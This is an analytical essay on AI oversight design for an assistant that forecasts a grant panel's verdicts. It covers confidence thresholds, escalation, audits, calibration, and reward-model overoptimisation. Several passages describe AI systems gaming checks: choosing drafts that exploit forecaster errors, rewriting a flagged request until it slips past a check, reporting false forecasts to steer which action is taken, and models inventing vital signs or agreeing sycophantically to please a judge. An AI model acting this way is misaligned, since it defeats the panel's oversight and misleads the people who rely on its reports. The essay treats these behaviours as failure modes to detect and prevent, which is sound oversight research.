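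A gate for coding agents can also create more questions than a user could answer. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. When a classifier withholds a necessary permission, the task either prompts the user or fails. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11% but left more risk from permissions it should not have granted. At the foundation's volume, those rates would mean 2,100 or 1,100 needless interruptions a month, for a panel with 100 hearings.

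An agent can ask fewer questions by learning from the user's earlier answers. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent with a classifier that does this. When a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the system inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and skipped a review of low-risk plans, though warning signs such as security-sensitive files still triggered one. The method can't easily distinguish a relaxed user from a tired one, so if someone approves 95% of requests because of the approval fatigue that Anthropic described, the agent will treat their inattention as permission to check in less often.

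### Anchoring and overload

These routing studies did not measure how people judge a case when they can see the system's forecast, or how their care changes as the queue grows. Madras and colleagues' simulated humans never saw a forecast. Without such measurements, the foundation can only work out how much harm either effect would do and then test whether it occurs.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Suppose the panel sees the forecast before it deliberates, and on 30% of the wrong forecasts it accepts an answer it would otherwise have rejected. It would then fail to correct 18 of the 60 errors among the 100 flagged cases. Those 18 forecasts would also be recorded as correct, so the forecaster would look better than it is. The foundation might respond by lowering the threshold, and the forecaster would learn from verdicts it had influenced.

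The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the forecast until each member has written down a verdict. The members can read it afterwards, in case it mentions a document they missed, and the foundation can record any changes of mind separately. To test for anchoring, the foundation could show the forecast from the start on a random half of low-stakes cases and hide it on the rest. If the panel disagreed with 60% of hidden forecasts but only 42% of visible ones, three months at 100 cases a month would probably be enough to detect the difference.

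A longer queue can do harm even if the panel remains conscientious. The panel has 150 hours, so hearing 400 cases instead of 100 would cut each hearing from an hour and a half to about 22 minutes. Suppose the 100 most doubtful cases contain 60 errors and the next 300 contain another 20. With full deliberation on the first 100, the panel corrects all 60. With short hearings on all 400, it could correct up to 80, but it would also review 320 correct forecasts. If haste led it to overturn 5% of those, it would add 16 errors, and it would have to correct 76 of the 80 wrong forecasts, or 95%, to do as well as it would with 100 hearings.

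A 22-minute decision is also not the considered verdict the assistant is supposed to forecast. If the foundation adds such decisions to its file, the assistant will gradually learn to predict the panel's hurried decisions. The foundation should cap the panel's queue at the number of cases it can hear properly and leave the rest to the middle tiers. If a reviewer or a default settles a case, the foundation should record that in the file, because neither outcome is a panel verdict.

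## Which errors remain among unflagged forecasts

At the 94% threshold, the foundation's weaker forecaster was wrong on nine (3%) of the 300 cases it accepted from the file. If it does equally well in use, the 6,000 forecasts that the assistant acts on each month will include 180 unflagged errors. Fixed-sequence testing certifies with 90% confidence that at most 5% of accepted forecasts are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones.

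Suppose 180 of the 6,000 accepted requests are transfers that benefit a relative of the grantee's director, and the panel would refuse all of them. The errors might be spread evenly over all kinds of request, or the forecaster might get every family transfer wrong and everything else right:

| | Errors spread evenly | Family transfers always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged errors a month | 180 | 180 |
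| Expected errors among the 300 accepted cases on file | 9 | 9 |
| Error rate on family transfers | 3% | 100% |
| Error rate on other requests | 3% | 0% |
| Unflagged errors if family transfers double | 185 | 360 |

The foundation would get the same certificate in both worlds, because the test counts errors regardless of what they have in common. But it is much more fragile in the second world. If family transfers doubled, the error rate would stay at 3% in the first world, but in the second, 360 of the 6,180 accepted forecasts would be wrong, or 5.8%, which is above the limit.

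Concentrated errors are easier to fix once someone finds them. A staff member who read the nine errors on file would see that all nine involved a relative, and one ruling from the panel could remove 180 errors a month. When errors are spread evenly, no single ruling would fix them, and the foundation needs a better forecaster or more hearings.

The forecaster could get every request of a rarer kind wrong without any of them appearing among the 300 accepted cases on file. If there were only 18 family transfers a month, there would be a 41% chance that the file included none.

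### How a threshold concentrates errors

Confidence thresholds can leave a forecaster's unflagged errors concentrated in certain groups of cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstention raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The effect was strongest where the model relied on a spuriously correlated feature, one that accompanies the right answer in most of the data but has no real connection to it.

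A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 9,000 of the month's requests are of a familiar kind on which the forecaster is right 95% of the time, and 1,000 are of a kind on which an old pattern misleads it, so that it is right only 40% of the time. Give each forecast a margin, which is its distance from an even forecast, counted as positive if the forecast is right and negative if it is wrong. If the margins in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the assistant abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero, the results are:

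| | Familiar kind | Misleading kind | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Accepted forecasts | 6,701 | 333 | 7,034 |
| Errors among them | 37 | 228 | 265 |
| Accuracy among accepted forecasts | 99.4% | 32% | 96.2% |

Abstention cuts the total number of errors the assistant acts on from 1,050 to 265, but the share from misleading requests rises from 57% to 86%. The forecaster tends to favor the wrong verdict on these requests, so its most confident forecasts about them are wrong more often than its less confident ones.

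In the same study, abstention improved accuracy for every group when the models had been trained to be about equally accurate on all groups before any abstention. Before it sets a threshold, the foundation could check whether accuracy differs between kinds of request, but only for kinds it has thought to distinguish.

### Where confident errors come from

A pattern that once predicted approval can become misleading even if the panel's standards stay the same. Suppose a program officer used to attach a cover note to requests she had already checked, and the panel approved nearly all of them. The forecaster learnt that a cover note predicts approval. Then the foundation's website starts adding a cover note to every request. The note no longer means that anyone has checked the request, but it still raises the forecaster's confidence. A novelty check based on the text would not flag these requests,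 since requests with cover notes are common on file.

A disagreement check would not help either if the second model had learnt from the same verdicts, because that model would also treat the note as a sign of approval. The agreement between the two models would then raise an ensemble's confidence.

Missing information can cause confident errors too. If a grantee leaves out the budget page that names the new employee, the forecaster may predict approval from the remaining pages, while a panel member would ask for the missing one. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether a model becomes less confident when it sees less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from 15 to 18 still frames and then from six. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both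 times.

Ortiz's results are less damning than its conclusion that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence. Cutting the number of frames by two-thirds, to six, raised the error rate over all answers only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so there was little reason for confidence to fall by two-thirds as well. Average stated confidence fell by about three percentage points, close to the drop in accuracy. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% while the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, which is what a user would want. The paper's example of an overconfident mistake had a stated confidence of 0.70, so that threshold would have excluded it.

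A separate test that used the probability of the answer token as the measure of confidence supports the conclusion better. When the model saw frames only from the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Some of the extra errors therefore came with nearly the same confidence as before.

### An objection raised once in a hundred rounds

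A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also make errors that go unflagged. In the comment on Christiano's scheme with the ten-barrel example, Yudkowsky imagined something important that a human would say in at least one of every 100 rounds of commands. The human probably won't say it in any given round, so a forecaster that picks the most likely response leaves it out of all 100 rounds. In his example, the result is catastrophic.

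At the foundation, a panel member might ask in one hearing out of 100 whether a grantee that needs so many small favors should keep its grant. For each request, the assistant forecasts with 99% confidence that nobody will ask. This is above the 94% threshold, and the forecast is right 99% of the time. If hearings are independent, a real panel would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of asking the question at least once in 100 hearings, but the assistant would never ask it.

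Yudkowsky also answered his own objection as he expected Christiano would. If the human speaks up at least once in 100 rounds, then after 99 silent rounds they are very likely to speak up in the last one, so a forecaster that predicts silence again is making a large error by ordinary standards.

The reply has more force if the system can abstain. Suppose the panel is certain to ask the question exactly once in 100 rounds and is equally likely to do so in any of them. If it has not asked before round k, the chance that it asks in round k is

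1 / (101 − k).

This probability rises from 1% in the first round to 2% in round 51 and 50% in round 99. A forecaster that took the history into account would fall below 94% confidence in round 85 and escalate. The panel would still hear the case, but on average about 35 rounds later than it would have raised the question itself.

Yudkowsky objected that a system that models people only partly could easily make this kind of error, and that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones. The independent hearings above illustrate the second problem. However long the silence has lasted, the question still has a 1% chance of coming up in the next round, and the forecaster's confidence never drops. So the reply works if the panel's unease builds up from one request to the next, but fails if the question comes up by chance.

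Yudkowsky mentioned a related case in which a human checks something from ten angles. If each check has an independent 30% chance of finding a problem, the human misses it on all ten only 3% of the time. A system that forecasts the most likely result of each check separately would miss it every time. Yudkowsky thought this case unlikely, because a person who misses a problem on one check tends to miss it on the others. He was more worried about the general pattern of small errors adding up.

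The foundation could have the assistant raise the question at random in 1% of cases. The question would then come up as often as it should, but usually about the wrong requests, and the error rate on each request would rise from 1% to almost 2%. It would be better to forecast the batch as a whole. There is a 63% chance that the panel would raise the question about at least one of the 100 requests, which is far too uncertain for the assistant to act on, so the batch would go to the panel.

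### Confidence after the cases change

To measure how well a confidence score picks out errors, it helps to know how well a perfect score would do. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a bound based on a score that ranks every right forecast above every wrong one. If the forecaster is right on a share a of all cases, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

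- 1, if c ≤ a;
- a/c, if c > a.

A forecaster that is right 80% of the time could reach 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 80%, and 89% at a coverage of 90%. The difference between this upper bound and the forecaster's actual accuracy at the same coverage is the *selective classification gap*. The foundation's weaker forecaster accepts 60% of cases, so if it is right on at least 60% overall, the bound is 100% and all 180 unflagged errors contribute to the gap.

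Rabanser and Papernot measured how the gap changes when the data shift. They rotated, stretched or moved artificial points, corrupted small photographs by increasing amounts, and tested cancer detection on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. As the shifts grew stronger, accuracy fell farther below the bound, and the models became confidently wrong. But the gap can also widen without the score becoming worse at ranking errors. When coverage is low enough for the bound to be 100%, the gap equals the error rate, which also rises if the model makes more mistakes of every kind.

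They attribute the gap to several sources, including unpredictable answers, an overly simple model, a poor ranking of errors, small samples and distribution shift. This is a useful checklist, but the theorem behind it is wrong as stated, because the term for an overly simple model is zero whenever the model predicts "yes". Suppose the panel approves 30% of requests at random and the forecaster always predicts approval with the same confidence. At 20% coverage the gap is 70%, but the terms that should bound it add up to only 30%. Adding a term for the difference between the forecaster's error rate and the lowest possible error rate would supply the missing 40%.

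Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors while its accuracy stays high. A foundation that buys its forecaster from a supplier therefore has a reason to test the scores itself.

### Confident errors in satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors. They trained a simple classifier on each of 16 image models' embeddings of clean satellite and aerial images. Some of the models were developed for satellite images and others for ordinary photographs. The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third strength and 15% at the fifth.

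On average over 15 of the models, 9.9% of test images were misclassified with more than 90% confidence and had embeddings that had moved by more than the median distance. The average was 14% for the satellite models and 6% for the models of ordinary photographs. This count leaves out confident errors on images whose embeddings moved less, so the full share of confident errors may be higher.

A 90% threshold would accept all of these errors. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings moved from a clean copy of the same image. The foundation has no clean copy of a new request, so to catch these errors using embeddings, it would have to measure distance from other cases, as the novelty checks do.

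The researchers also had each model abstain on the 10% of images it was least confident about. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew. They conclude that abstention cannot deal with confident errors. But part of the decline is arithmetic. When a model is right on only 15% of images, abstaining on 10% of them can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every abstention avoids an error.

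Their other measure allows a fairer comparison. It is the average gap below the perfect-ranking bound over all levels of coverage, and a score that ranked images at random would get about −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. The table compares the two, using average accuracies, so the last column is only approximate:

| Images | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap with random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
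| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Cloud, third strength | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, fifth strength | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

Confidence became much worse at identifying errors but was still better than chance, so saying it "cannot" identify them is too strong for the average model. For a few models, though, abstaining under heavy noise slightly lowered accuracy.

Ensembles reduced calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud, but for one satellite model the ensemble was worse than a single classifier under the heaviest cloud. Each ensemble combined five classifiers that used the same embeddings, so none of them could use information the embeddings left out. At the foundation, five forecasters that all read the same incomplete summary of a request would have the same weakness.

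Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite models were more overconfident because their embeddings changed less when the image changed, so the classifier had little basis for lowering its confidence. Their evidence is a correlation across 15 models from one run, but one model with very stable embeddings was the least overconfident.

### When abstention stops helping

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asked when a stricter threshold reliably improves results. Under the theorem, accuracy among accepted cases never falls as the threshold rises, provided that cases in any confidence band are no more accurate than the cases above that band. The foundation's file meets this condition. Error rates were 0% for scores of at least 99%, 3% between 97% and 99%, 6% between 94% and 97%, and 10% between 90% and 94%.

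Doku tests whether this condition holds for two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from missing data, as with a new customer, and the other from changed circumstances. The main test used 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars a person would give a film, and its confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had for that person or film. In one version, the test ratings came from people who were not in the training data. In another, they came from a later period than the training ratings.

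The table gives the typical error in stars after the system dropped its least confident predictions. The last column uses disagreement among five models instead of the number of ratings:

| Predictions dropped | New people | Later ratings | Later ratings, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

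As the model abstained on more predictions, the error among the rest kept falling for new people. For later ratings, it fell at first and then rose, until abstaining on a quarter of the predictions left a higher error than abstaining on none. The number of old ratings showed how much evidence the model had about a person's past taste, but not whether that taste had changed.

The equivalent at the foundation would be a confidence score based on the number of similar cases on file. Suppose the panel approved 80 requests for conference travel and then decided last spring to stop paying for flights. The assistant would be most confident about travel because it has the most verdicts there, even though they all predate the panel's decision and are out of date.

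Doku also tried to repair the score by updating the thresholds with recent ratings, but this did not help. Over four periods, the average error with 15% abstention was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with fixed ones. Nearly all the difference came from the first period, when there were no recent ratings to use. New thresholds cannot correct a score that ranks cases in the wrong order. A confidence score based on how recent the ratings were did better than one based on the number of ratings, and one based on disagreement among the five models did best.

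These differences are at most a few hundredths of a star, and the evidence that abstention fails after a change comes from one dataset. The rise to 1.035 is probably real, because dropping predictions at random kept the error between 1.024 and 1.028. Unlike the satellite ensembles, the five models succeeded, which shows that models that share their training data can still disagree about many difficult cases, even if they agree on some that they all get wrong.

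### From images and films to verdicts

None of these experiments tested a language model that forecasts a panel's considered verdict. Simulated cloud hides part of an image but doesn't change the right answer. In a grant request, a family tie changes the verdict even though the rest of the request stays the same. The heaviest corruptions also made the image models too inaccurate to be useful, and a foundation would notice if its assistant were right only 15% of the time. The 9.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many confident errors to expect among grant decisions.

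The general problem carries over, because any forecaster's confidence depends on the features it uses, and those features may not respond to the change that matters. The evidence from text, described earlier, is mixed. The small language models that Saeed and colleagues tested made many confident errors on unfamiliar material, but Jung and colleagues' guarantee held when the chatbots changed. The amount of change probably matters more than whether the input is an image or text.

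Doku's film ratings are the closest match in one respect, since they record people's judgments as those judgments change. The foundation could repeat the test on its own file by calibrating on the oldest 250 verdicts and counting the errors among the newest 250. If the newest cases have many more high-confidence errors than the oldest, the file is too old to support its threshold.

### Abstention on cases that people find hard

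There is also good evidence that systems often abstain on the cases they are more likely to get wrong. Doku tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Its accuracy rose steadily from 35% on all stays to 93% on the 3% it was most confident about. In Ortiz's video test with all the frames, a stricter threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 1.9%, but the system then answered only 17% of the questions.

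Human disagreement is a more direct test of a system that forecasts people's judgments. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on comparisons where Jung and colleagues' system abstained, compared with 90.2% where it gave a verdict. If every comparison had three annotators, these averages would mean that annotators split two to one on 56% of the abstained comparisons and 29% of the accepted ones.

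The system therefore tended to abstain where people disagreed, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But levels of agreement overlap a great deal between the abstained and accepted comparisons. Assuming three annotators, 44% of the abstentions fell on comparisons that people agreed on. The averages also cover all accepted comparisons, most of which the system judged correctly, so they do not show whether its remaining errors fell on disputed comparisons or unanimous ones.

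That difference matters to the foundation. If the assistant approves an extension that the panel would have refused by two votes to one, one member would have made the same error. If it approves the transfer to the director's brother, which all three would refuse, it has missed something that every member would have noticed. A score that tracks human disagreement can flag the extension, but it provides no basis for flagging the transfer, because the members agree about it.

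The foundation can look up the votes on the nine errors in its file. If most were two-to-one, its unflagged errors are mainly close calls. If most were unanimous, the forecaster is missing a consideration that the panel finds obvious, and the staff should read those cases together to identify it.

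## When actions are chosen for their forecast approval

So far the foundation's assistant has forecast verdicts on requests as they arrive. It could also write its own proposals and act on the one with the highest forecast approval. For example, when a grantee has $20,000 left at the end of a project, the assistant might draft 50 ways to spend it, forecast the panel's approval of each, and carry out the highest-scoring one.

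This kind of search favors overestimates. Suppose the panel would refuse one draft in 100 that the forecaster nevertheless scores above every acceptable draft. An assistant that acts on a single draft makes this mistake 1% of the time. An assistant that picks the best of 50 makes it whenever the 50 include at least one such draft, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 500 drafts, the probability is 99%. A confidence threshold would flag none of these actions, because they have the highest scores.

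Choosing the highest forecast also turns small random errors into a bias. If the panel has an 80% chance of approving each of the 50 drafts, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest forecast will average about 91%. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, with Jensen's inequality. Even if every estimate is right on average, the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option, and usually higher.

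A forecaster can also be good at comparing requests but poor at comparing drafts for the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer it scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over random choice. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%.

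### Why the calibration file no longer applies

In the foundation's file, 100 of the 500 cases scored at least 99% and none of those forecasts was wrong, so the 90% upper bound on their error rate was 2.3%. This result is compatible with a rare but serious flaw. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 ordinary drafts score at least 99%, and that the ten with the highest scores are all wrong. The error rate among the 2,000 is 0.5%, well within the bound. But an assistant that picks the highest-scoring of 50 drafts will choose one of the ten bad ones 4.9% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, it would take about 490 wrong actions, compared with ten if it acted on a random draft each time.

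The bound fails because it assumes exchangeability. A randomly picked draft may be exchangeable with the filed cases, but the winning draft is not, because it was chosen over 49 others and no filed case was selected that way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a similar failure when researchers follow up only cases with a high predicted value.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) restores exchangeability by comparing the selected case only with a reference set of calibration cases that would also have been selected in its place. To build this set, the foundation would compare each of its 500 filed cases with the 49 losing drafts and keep those with a higher forecast approval than all 49. On average, only about 20 would remain. Even if all 20 forecasts were right, the 90% upper bound on the error rate would be 11%.

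### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

AI developers have the same problem when they use a reward model to choose or train a language model's answers. As they optimise harder for high scores, the quality of the answers first rises and then falls. Researchers call this *reward-model overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the pattern in an early study that later work builds on.

A common remedy is to rank actions by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the forecast minus a penalty for uncertainty. A novel draft with a forecast of 97% and a penalty of 10 points would then lose to a familiar one with a forecast of 92% and a penalty of 2. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the penalty by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does worse on unusual answers, so its prediction error serves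 as a measure of novelty:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write up to 512 answers to each question and measured how often the selected answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
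|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where the researchers had trained the small network. But ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did almost as well there, and better on the other two sets. A typical answer is often correct in mathematics, so this result may not carry over to grants, where an assistant that picked typical answers would tend to repeat what the foundation has always done. Like other novelty checks, the penalty could also reject a harmless request because it was written in rhyming couplets, and miss a conflict of interest, such as a request from the director's brother.

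### Forecasters that share an error

Another way to be cautious is to use several forecasters and rank each draft by the lowest score it receives. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) compares this rule with two others, ranking by the average score and ranking by the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three rules come from earlier work by Coste and colleagues.

Suppose two forecasters each wrongly give the top score to one draft in 100, and an AI ranks 50 drafts by the lower of their two scores and picks the best. If the forecasters' errors are independent, both are wrong on one draft in 10,000, and the AI picks such a draft only 0.5% of the time. If they share half their errors, it picks one 22% of the time, and adding more forecasters with the same shared errors will not lower that rate.

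Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure this loss of independence. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Their four judges counted as about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which no number of judges could count as more than 1.8. They measured errors against another learned judge, however, and its own mistakes look like an error that all four share, so 1.5 may be too low.

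They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the forecasters' scores alone. If every forecaster added 20 points to drafts that mention children, the scores would be the same as if the panel really valued those drafts that much more. One needs the panel's verdicts to tell the two cases apart.

In a test with real models, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 questions. Using the minimum score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, gave 13. Perfect selection would have given 44. Afrin and Shihab conclude that no rule clearly beats the plain average, but a difference of one question is too small to show whether any rule is better. The generator was also very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct.

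Using different kinds of model may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges on human-labelled data. On criteria with graded scales, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

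### A calibrated limit on the search

The foundation can also limit how far the search takes the assistant from its ordinary behaviour by having it write fewer drafts. Picking the best of N drafts makes any kind of action at most N times as common as it would be if the assistant acted on a random draft. For the flaw that affects one draft in 1,000, writing five drafts instead of 50 keeps the resulting error rate below 0.5%.

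Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose such a limit from data. They start with a safe policy, whose risk is already acceptable, and an optimised policy that aims for high reward. They then cap how much more often the combined policy may take any action than the safe one does:

1. Start with a very low cap, which keeps the policy close to the safe one.
2. Estimate the risk at that cap from past cases, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.
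3. Raise the cap step by step and stop before the estimated risk, plus a margin, exceeds the target.

The weights correct for the change in behaviour because the system has access to each policy's probability of taking each action. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), prediction ranges on robot data that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 55% of the time under the largest shift. With estimated weights, they did so 90.9% of the time.

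Choosing a cap by picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe favors underestimates of risk, and weighting alone does not remove this bias. Prinster and colleagues therefore add to their guarantee a term that grows with how much the chosen cap changes when one case is replaced. In a test that optimised token sequences, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the constraints without a cap. Moderate caps kept violations near the target and slightly improved the results, but the targets at which this happened allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the constraints, far more than a foundation could tolerate. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the risk may exceed the target for the set someone actually has.

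### Deliberating on the actions the search selects

The panel can learn more about these errors by reviewing the drafts that the search selects. If it reviews 100 random drafts, it has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one example of the flaw that affects one draft in 1,000. If it reviews the drafts selected by 100 searches of 50 drafts each, the chance is 99%.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea, called *envelope sampling*, in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They estimated what a model would produce after training against the current judge, gave extra weight to the rarer outputs, and collected expert labels on a sample. They then corrected the judge before the real training started.

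In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the eight notes were ordinary, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With envelope samples instead, the share fell to 1.0%.

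The other experiment measured sycophancy. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

These are large differences for the same number of labels. But the sycophancy test allowed only two answers to each of 58 questions, so the labels could cover nearly every possible mistake. The method also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which users usually can't check. In the clinical test, the model that supplied the labels also measured the results, so any mistakes it made would not show up.

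Once the forecaster has learnt to reject one kind of bad draft, the search may find another, so the panel has to keep judging the winning drafts while training continues. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the language model again. A much larger reward model stood in for the overseer.

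After one round, heavy optimisation drove the overseer's score below zero. After four rounds the score stayed positive, but improvements faded after the third and some overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the language model from its original version each time. A model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. The models were tiny and the overseer was simulated, but the foundation could still keep its old verdicts and restart any training from the original assistant.

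Asking the panel only when forecasters disagree would be a poor substitute, because they agree about the errors they share.

### Rewards that distort escalation

Optimisation can also distort the decision to escalate if the foundation trains the assistant on the wrong measure of success. Suppose the assistant's forecasts for four requests have a 99%, 97%, 90% and 60% chance of being right. As in the earlier example, a deliberation costs $100 and a wrong action costs $2,000, so the assistant should act only when that chance is above 95%.

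| Requests acted on | Escalations | Accuracy on accepted cases | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | $400 |
| 99% | 3 | 99% | $320 |
| 99% and 97% | 2 | 98% | $280 |
| 99%, 97% and 90% | 1 | 95.3% | $380 |
| All four | 0 | 86.5% | $1,080 |

A reward for few escalations would train the assistant to act on all four requests, the choice with the highest loss. A reward based only on accuracy in accepted cases would train it to act only on the request it is most confident about and escalate the rest. Over a month of 10,000 requests, it could get the best score by accepting one and sending the other 9,999 to the panel.

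A stated price for abstaining avoids both problems. In the rule that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns 0. Acting has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so it pays only when p is above τ. With τ at 95%, the best total in the example comes from acting on the first two requests, which is also the cheapest choice.

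The penalty for a wrong answer has to match the confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a 75% threshold requires a penalty of three points, and a 95% threshold requires 19. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects an earlier prompt that set the threshold at 75% but the penalty at two points, which matches a threshold of only 67%.

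This rule rewards good decisions but not accurate confidence scores. To reward both, the foundation could apply the Brier score to accepted forecasts and a fixed penalty to each escalation. For a threshold t above 50%, the right penalty is t(1 − t), or 0.0475 at 95%. A forecaster that is 90% sure would then do better to escalate than to claim 95%, which would give it an expected Brier score of 0.0925. If the penalty were 0.25, a forecaster that is only 80% sure would do better to claim 95% than to escalate, because its expected Brier score would be 0.1825.

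Even a well-designed score can reward false forecasts when the forecasts determine which action the assistant takes. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if a decision-maker always picks the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule guarantees truthful reports. Suppose the forecaster believes one draft has a 60% chance of approval and another 5%, and receives a Brier score, where lower is better, only for the draft that the assistant picks. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the assistant picks the first draft and the expected score is 0.24. If the forecaster gives the first draft 0%, the assistant picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.0475. The panel would almost certainly refuse the second draft, and the false forecast about the first is never checked because the assistant didn't pick it.

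*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard fix, in which the decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and the scores are adjusted accordingly. The decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that looks bad. The foundation can avoid this because its assistant forecasts verdicts rather than consequences, so the panel can deliberate on a randomly drawn losing draft without anyone carrying it out.

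The assistant could also avoid escalation by rewriting a flagged draft until it passes. Suppose the panel would refuse a transfer, and a check catches 90% of the ways to word it. If each rewrite has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 rewrites will pass 88% of the time. The foundation should therefore escalate the request as soon as any version is flagged, and show the panel every version.

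## Auditing unflagged forecasts and recalibrating

The panel gives verdicts only on flagged cases, so its verdicts don't measure how often unflagged forecasts are wrong. Suppose the assistant escalates 4,000 requests in a month and acts on its forecasts for another 6,000. The panel could hear 50 of the escalated requests and find 20 wrong forecasts whether the other 6,000 forecasts contain no errors or 600.

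Some errors come to light without an audit. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, contrasts credit-card fraud, which the customer eventually reports, with a page of hate speech that a filter passes as harmless, which usually nobody reports. At the foundation, a grantee whose extension the assistant wrongly refuses will probably complain, but one who wrongly receives $4,000 for the director's brother won't, so the foundation can't rely on complaints to find wrong approvals.

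### What a random draw guarantees

Christiano proposes that the overseer judge a random sample of forecasts, including those that look safe. Developers usually label some data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two ways this can fail. The cases may change after training, or the training data may contain a misleading pattern, such as the cover note that once meant a program officer had checked the request. Christiano would therefore draw the panel's cases at random only after the assistant has made its forecasts, and keep training the assistant on the verdicts. The coin-flip proposal puts this into practice.

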